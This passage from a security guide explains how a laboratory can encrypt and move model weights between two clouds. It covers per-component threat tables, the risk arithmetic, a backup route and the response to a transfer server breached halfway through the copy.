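| Storage account (outbox or inbox) | No | Changes fail the checks | Yes | Encryption before upload; original kept elsewhere |
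| Network gateway | No | Changes fail the checks | Yes | Encryption before upload; backup route |
| Signing identity | No | Only with access to the storage and key path too | Yes | Approvers compare the manifest's hash |
| KMS | Only with the encrypted files and wrapped key | No | Yes | A different company runs the storage |
| Administrator | Yes, if one person controls both the files and the key rules | Yes, with control of the destination or the signing process | Yes | Different people manage storage, keys and machines |
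| Encryption host | Yes | Yes, unless the training system signed the original files | Yes | No incoming connections; very little software |
| Destination | Yes | Yes | Yes | Attestation; limits on outgoing data |

The laboratory still needs its own encryption when it uses the private link. AWS encrypts the connections between its routers and Google's, but each company's network handles the traffic unencrypted on its own side. If the laboratory had relied on that protection alone, a compromised gateway in either cloud might have exposed the model.

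An attacker who steals the signing identity gains more than the table might suggest. The destination's public key is not secret, so they could encrypt a different model, wrap its data key for the destination and sign a false manifest. They would still need to put the false files in the inbox and send the wrapped key. If the approvers have recorded the genuine manifest's hash on a separate device, they can reject the false one before releasing a key.

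The administrator's row depends on how the laboratory assigns permissions. If one person can download the inbox and change the KMS rules, that person's account is a single point of failure, however many machines the transfer uses. Threshold keys can prevent this only if the same administrator can't reset the key holders' accounts.

### The machines that still hold readable weights

Three systems can each expose the model alone: the training storage with the original files, the encryption host and the destination. If each has an independent 2% chance of compromise in a year, the chance that at least one exposes the weights is 1 − 0.98³, or about 5.9%, compared with 11% for the six components in the opening example under the same assumption. More encryption between the clouds cannot reduce the remaining 5.9%.

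The laboratory could encrypt the files on the training system, which already holds them, instead of using a separate encryption host. One fewer machine would then hold readable weights. But a training system runs a lot of software and has many users, so an attacker there might interfere with the encryption or steal the data key. A separate host makes more sense if the laboratory starts it from a clean copy for each transfer, gives it read access only to this checkpoint, and erases it afterwards.

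Limiting the encryption host's outgoing connections does not fully contain a malicious encryption program. Each file's salt is supposed to be 32 random bytes, the same size as the data key. The program could encrypt the data key with a secret the attacker knows and use the result as a salt. The salt would look random, every tag would be valid, and anyone who knew the secret could decrypt a copy taken from the outbox.

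This attack needs both a malicious program and access to the encrypted files, but a successful theft would leave nothing unusual in the KMS logs. The laboratory should use a small program whose source it has inspected, and compare independent builds of it. It could also have a second machine encrypt the files again with a different product. The second machine would receive only encrypted files, so it would add a safeguard without adding another place to steal the model.

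The cloud companies also remain in a privileged position, because Cloud A controls the hardware under the encryption host and Cloud B controls the hardware under the destination. Confidential computing can reduce what their administrators see, but the attacks on attestation have exposed its limits.

### A backup route

AWS spreads the capacity of its private link over at least two buildings with separate power and networking. This protects against a local fault, but not against a stolen login or a bug in the copying program, because every path uses the same login and program.

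A better backup would send the same encrypted files over the public internet to a storage company independent of both clouds. It would use a second transfer server with a different operating system and copying program. Different staff would run it, with logins that the main route's identity system cannot create or reset. The destination would collect the files and run the same checks.

Suppose the main route is unavailable 2% of the time and the backup 5% of the time. If the failures are independent, both are unavailable only 0.1% of the time. But if both routes depend on a login service that is down 1% of the time, the laboratory has no route at least 1% of the time, and much of the benefit of the backup is lost.

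The two routes still share the encryption host, the KMS and the destination. The backup route helps with a broken link or a compromised transfer server, but not with a KMS outage. A second KMS would fix that, but two services could then unwrap a data key for the model.

A second route also gives attackers another chance to copy the encrypted files. If that chance is 2% for each route, using both raises the overall chance to about 4%. This matters little while the data key is safe. But if the backup is an ordinary file-transfer gateway that decrypts the files, it adds a fourth place where one compromise exposes the model. If each place has a 2% chance of being compromised in a year, the yearly risk rises from 5.9% to 7.8%.

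Attackers might block the main route to push the laboratory onto a weaker backup. The backup route must therefore follow the same encryption and approval rules, even in an emergency. The laboratory should keep it empty and switched off until it is needed, and test it regularly with a dummy file.

### A breach halfway through

Suppose the transfer server has copied 160 of the 400 files when its software supplier phones to warn of a zero-day. The laboratory finds an unfamiliar login on the server. The KMS has not yet released the data key.

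The first step is to stop the copy and disconnect the server from both clouds. Staff should leave it running if they can isolate it, because switching it off would erase evidence in memory. They should also suspend the KMS permission, so nobody can approve a key release by mistake.

Next, the laboratory revokes the server's logins to the outbox and inbox, along with any other credentials stored on it. It should then try the old credentials to confirm that both clouds reject them. That test would have shown that Microsoft's expired signing key and LiteLLM's leaked master key still worked.

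Investigators then copy the logs from the server, both storage accounts, the link and the KMS to a system that the server could not reach. They also save the server's disk and memory. The storage logs are especially useful because an attacker who controls the server cannot normally edit them.

Those logs may show that the attackers took more than the 40% of files the server had copied. If the server's login could read the whole outbox, they may have taken all 400. The laboratory can limit such a loss in future by uploading 20 files at a time and deleting each batch from the outbox after Cloud B has checked it. An attacker who broke in late in the transfer would then find only 100 gigabytes there.

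The laboratory now has to decide whether the data key was exposed.

| Evidence | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|
| Only the transfer server was compromised, and the KMS logs show no unwrapping | The attackers probably have encrypted files but no key |
| The KMS logs show a request that nobody can explain | Treat the key as exposed |
| The KMS logs are missing or an attacker could have changed them | Treat the key as exposed |
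| Attackers reached the encryption host while it held the weights or the key | Treat the model as stolen |

The intruders reached only the transfer server, which never had the data key. The laboratory could probably resume with file 161, but starting again is safer and adds little time. Re-encrypting everything takes about 17 minutes, and copying the first 160 files again takes about 15. The approvers issue a new transfer identifier, and the laboratory creates a new data key, a new key pair for the destination and a new manifest.

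The new keys do not protect encrypted files that the attackers already have. The laboratory should destroy the old private key and any remaining copies of the old data key as soon as investigators confirm they do not need them. It should treat the stolen files as a risk until the KMS provider's recovery period ends.

The laboratory needs to restart the transfer on a clean server, not on the old one with a patch installed. If no patch exists yet, it can use the backup route after confirming that the route does not run the affected software. It should also find out how the attackers got in before restarting the encryption host. If they reached the transfer server through an administrator's computer, that computer may also have access to the machines that hold readable weights.
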